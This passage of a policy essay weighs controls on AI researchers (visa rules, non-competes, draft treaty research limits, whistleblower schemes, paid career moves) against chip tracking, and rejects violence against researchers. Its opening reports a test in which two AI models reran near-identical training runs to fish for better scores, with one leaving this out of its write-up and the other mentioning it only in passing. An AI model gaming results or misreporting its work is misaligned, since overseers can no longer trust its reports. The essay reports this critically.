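*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test of invention, also from October. Their research group, Epoch AI, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. It asked them to invent a training method as good as one in a recent human paper that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's improvement, or 15 percent after accounting for the fact that its method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

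Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned the repeats only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training still failed to match it fully. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks.

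This test may be too strict a comparison with people, because it used a single paper whose method had worked, and most human teams that try to invent a training method probably fail too. But the misleading write-ups are a serious weakness regardless, because a skilled person has to check everything.

Later evidence is also mixed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of the standard for an employee on real tasks from the organization's own work. In the same month, the evaluation group METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that models' research abilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

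The two October tests are compatible. The best models can now beat good researchers at improving a well-defined score, but they are less reliable at finding a new method and judging honestly whether it works. A lab could probably replace someone who mainly designs routine experiments. Replacing the people who choose research directions and catch the models' mistakes would be harder, and each of them now directs more work than before. For a while, automation could make these few people more important and most others easier to replace.

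That period may be too short for a policy to use. The ISTC opened more than two years after Germany first proposed an international program. If the efficiency that Jaffe and Sherburn measured kept doubling every three months, it would grow about 250-fold in two years. The trend may well slow, but a program that depended on human researchers staying scarce could be out of date before it started.

### Controls already aimed at people

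Governments and companies already restrict AI experts, mostly to keep the experts' knowledge inside the country or company. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that China's government had told leading AI researchers and executives to avoid visiting the United States, because it worried that they might reveal secrets or that American authorities might detain them. People could still go, but they were supposed to report their plans beforehand and describe their meetings afterwards. The Information reported soon after that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

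Such limits, which Russia also placed on its weapons scientists, can reduce leaks, but they make a career in the field less attractive. They also have no effect on knowledge that researchers have already published.

In the United States, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national counts as an export to that person's home country, even if both people are in the same office. An employer may need a license before showing the technology to a foreign engineer. The rule does not apply to permanent residents, published information or most basic university research. It covers much of the know-how for making advanced chips, but in 2025 it did not generally cover methods for training AI models.

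A stricter American rule of October 2022 required Americans to get a license before supporting the production of advanced chips at certain plants in China. Within days, equipment suppliers were pulling American staff out of Chinese factories. The rule worked quickly because the United States could punish its own citizens and companies, and because these plants relied on a few foreign suppliers. A similar rule for AI research would affect a field that depends much less on visiting engineers.

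Visa policy can keep foreign experts out or bring them in. In 2020 the United States barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's military. In September 2025 it introduced a $100,000 fee for many new H-1B visas, which American technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. China introduced a new visa for young scientists and engineers the next month. Keeping foreign researchers out protects some secrets but leaves those researchers available to a rival. After 1945, the United States chose instead to bring in German rocket specialists.

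Companies can also use non-compete terms to stop employees from joining a rival for a set time. California, where many of the leading labs are based, does not enforce them against ordinary employees. British courts sometimes do, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was paying some staff in Britain not to work for competitors for up to a year. These payments are the nearest thing in AI to an ISTC grant, since the employer pays an expert to keep knowledge from spreading. A month's delay may be more effective in AI than in nuclear weapons work, because AI methods go out of date so quickly. But it protects one company's lead and does not slow the field as a whole.

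### Research limits in draft treaties

MIRI's draft goes much further than any existing control. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban AI training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations in total, and runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need its approval. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The draft would also ban research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the limits harder to verify.

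Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but consider it necessary because better methods would gradually make limits on chips ineffective. They use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a training run at the legal limit could achieve what would have required 27 times as much computing when the treaty began. A single breakthrough could have a similar effect without warning. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, was equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

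Much of this research could also take place below the limit on chips. Scher cites an analysis which found that about half of the new methods in the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had needed fewer than eight H100s or their equivalent to develop. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. This is the best argument for some control on people, since a small research project may leave little else to detect. But researchers usually have to test a promising idea at a larger scale before anyone can rely on it, and those tests are easier to notice.

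Scher lists 28 measures that might help governments check whether others are obeying the research limits. Many apply directly to people:

- Governments could reward whistleblowers and offer asylum to them and their families. One model is a US financial regulator's program, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.
- Inspectors could interview researchers, with lie detectors as an extra check if the technology improves.
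- Auditors could work full-time inside AI companies, as government inspectors do at American nuclear power plants.
- Companies could have to install monitoring software on researchers' work devices and submit research plans and papers for review.
- Intelligence agencies could run sting operations to catch people who were willing to join a secret project.

For secret projects, Scher expects the most from whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. For companies that have declared themselves to inspectors, Scher prefers automatic checks of code and of requests to AI models, with human review only when a check finds something suspicious.

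The Iraqi interviews suggest some problems with these plans. Scher proposes that a researcher's home country might oversee interviews to prevent inspector misconduct. A government hiding a project could use that oversight to keep its researchers quiet, much as the presence of officials inhibited Iraqi scientists. Asylum might not help either, since no Iraqi scientist accepted the similar offer in Resolution 1441 before the war began.

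An AI researcher in California who reported a violation would be in much less danger than an Iraqi scientist under Saddam Hussein, and would mainly risk being sued or losing a career. Legal protection and money could make a real difference to that researcher, but they would do less for one in China, where the state could punish relatives who stayed behind. Monitoring under a treaty between the two countries would therefore probably reveal more about American violations than Chinese ones, unless it included strong methods that did not depend on people coming forward.

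Even so, a single informant can matter a great deal, as Hussein Kamel did in Iraq. The risk that one of several hundred staff will talk could deter a government from starting a secret AI project. The deterrent would be weaker if AI systems did most of the work and the project needed only a dozen people.

Even honest researchers could not prove that they were not thinking about a forbidden subject. Forbidden research would also be hard to define. Scher leaves the definition open and warns that well-meaning governments could damage research they did not intend to restrict.

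Scher guesses that a criminal ban would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, and calls this figure speculative. If 20,000 people did this work before the ban, the remaining effort would equal that of 200 to 2,000 people. That is more people than ever designed American nuclear weapons at one time, though they would be scattered and would have to hide their chips.

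No government has adopted these proposals, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for a full treaty does not yet exist.

### Tracking people and tracking chips

There are far fewer AI researchers than AI chips, but monitoring people is much more intrusive than monitoring chips. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 AI chips of one type in the third quarter of 2026 alone, with as much combined computing power as 2 million H100s.

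| | People | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Number to track | Thousands to tens of thousands of researchers | Millions |
| What inspectors need | Interviews, and access to work devices, travel records and communications | Factory records and access to data centers |
| What they are likely to miss | Unknown researchers, private thoughts and copies of AI models | Small groups of chips and secret data centers |
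| Main danger of abuse | Repression of researchers and political opponents | Theft of commercial and military secrets |

Chips are easier to track than their number suggests. Only a handful of companies can make the most advanced ones, and training a leading model takes thousands of them in one place and a lot of electricity. An inspector can count chips without asking what anyone believes or whom they met. But even small losses could matter. If 1 percent of Broadcom's shipments for that quarter disappeared, the missing chips would have as much computing power as 20,000 H100s, enough for 1,250 groups of the largest size that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored.

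Screening people produces many false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose governments monitor 20,000 researchers, of whom 20 are breaking the rules. A screening method that flags 80 percent of the violators and 5 percent of everyone else would pick out 16 violators and 999 innocent people, so fewer than 2 percent of those flagged would be guilty. Investigators could follow up with interviews and searches, but about a thousand innocent people would face suspicion first.

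The same records could also show who criticizes the government or wants to leave the country. Scher and colleagues admit that tracking researchers could help an authoritarian government, but they argue that the current race is more dangerous because whoever first controlled a superintelligence could gain enormous power. This argument is reasonable if their forecast is right. Someone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely or distant would have much less reason to accept the surveillance.

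The case for starting with chips seems strong. Tracking them infringes on fewer people's rights, and it would remain useful even if AI systems took over most of the research. Among the measures aimed at people, protecting whistleblowers has the fewest drawbacks because it does not require monitoring the whole profession.

Governments would also need to control AI models that could replace researchers. Scher suggests, for instance, that a treaty might limit code to 5 percent of a model's training data and require the model to score badly on tests of AI research. Companies would have to guard the weights of more capable models. Scher doubts that their security could stop a determined state, and says that evaluators cannot yet establish the upper limit of a model's abilities.

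### Paying researchers to do other work

No program like the ISTC exists for AI researchers, but some have moved into safety work by choice. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, which evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. He argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety.

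The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, asked others to make a similar move that October. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he argues that the companies' safety work does too little to slow a dangerous race and sometimes conflicts with their aim to release the next model. He accepts that employees have real reasons to stay, including access to information that outsiders lack.

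Bengio can also offer researchers similar work. LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded in 2025, is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have given it CAN$300 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Such an offer may well persuade more people than an appeal alone, as with the German engineers in Egypt.

The cost of a larger program depends mostly on how closely it matches AI companies' pay. Jaffe and Sherburn valued their experts' time at $119 an hour, or about $238,000 for a 2,000-hour year, which is probably well below what leading labs pay. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million across all employees in 2025, not including salaries. The ISTC paid about $4,960 for a full year of work in 2001.

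| Pay for one full-time year | 1,000 people | 10,000 people | Multiple of ISTC pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,960 (ISTC, 2001) | $5 million | $50 million | 1 |
| $238,000 (TasteVal experts) | $238 million | $2.4 billion | 48 |
| $1.5 million (OpenAI stock pay, 2025) | $1.5 billion | $15 billion | about 300 |

Inflation since 2001 accounts for roughly half of each multiple. The totals leave out chips and offices, and chips would be a large expense for anyone doing serious AI safety research. Bengio puts LawZero's funding at more than $200 million. If LawZero spent it only on pay, it would cover about 840 years of work at the lower rate or 130 at the higher one.

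These sums are large for a scientific grant program but small for the AI industry. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, about $110 million a day. Paying 1,000 researchers $1.5 million each for a year would cost about as much as two weeks of that computing.

Governments could therefore afford such a program, but AI companies could also afford to undermine it. If researchers left, the companies could raise pay, hire others or use more AI. Suppose a program pays 1,000 people $1.5 million a year each to leave, and the companies replace 800 of them with equally good researchers. The workforce shrinks by 200, at a cost of $7.5 million a year for each position removed. If AI models could do all the work of those who left, the program would not slow research. The ISTC did not have this problem, because when a Russian laboratory replaced a scientist, that did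 not make it easier for Iran to get a bomb.

The researchers most willing to leave may also be the wrong ones for the program. Bengio appeals to people who put safety first, and many of them may already work on safety. Their departure could weaken safety work inside the companies while leaving in place the people who make models more capable. That would be a poor result unless those who left could do more from outside, as Benton hopes to do at METR. A program that paid people to stop capabilities research would have to check what they had worked on before and what they did afterwards. In Russia, the Energy Department struggled even to check scientists' past work.

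Paying AI experts to change jobs seems more useful for building up safety research and independent evaluation than for slowing AI down. Each person who joins an understaffed evaluator adds to its capacity, even if the old employer fills the vacancy.

### Violence against researchers

No public evidence establishes that any state has killed someone for doing AI research. Iran has made one such accusation since the 2025 war, about Ali Ehsanian, a researcher in AI and wireless networks who died in Nice in spring 2026. The Iranian state channel PressTV's *Mystery surrounds death of Iranian AI pioneer in France* (2026) presented the death as part of a long Israeli campaign against Iranian science.

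According to Ben Ari, the channel said that all the evidence pointed to the Mossad but gave no details of how Ehsanian died. It dated the death to March 28, while Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, placed it in April. Baghaei also connected the case with the murders of two other Iranians in France and raised concerns about racism, which would be a different motive. By PressTV's own account, the French police had not confirmed a murder investigation, and prosecutors had announced no charges or suspects. Ehsanian worked with Iran's defense ministry during his military service from 2018 to 2020, but that is not evidence of how he died. The accusation remains unproven, and it is not clear that anyone killed him.

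The legal and moral case against killing AI researchers is stronger than the case against killing most of Iran's weapons scientists was. Nearly all AI researchers are civilians, many work in countries at peace, and most of their work has ordinary commercial uses. Even in a war, improving a general-purpose AI model would fall far short of direct participation in hostilities. An attack by a private person would be a crime.

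Violence would also be unlikely to slow AI much. Iran kept its program going after losing people from a far smaller group of specialists. AI companies could draw on thousands of other researchers, a large published literature, and increasingly on models that do part of the work. Governments would probably respond by moving research to guarded, secret sites. Researchers would have good reason to hide their names and avoid inspectors, as Iran's scientists did.

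MIRI's draft treaty starts enforcement with diplomacy and sanctions, then allows countries to escalate to "other means at their disposal" to disrupt a dangerous project. Any treaty of this kind should explicitly rule out attacks on individual researchers. Such a treaty would depend on some researchers reporting violations, and they would be much less likely to do so if a list of AI experts might also be used to choose targets.
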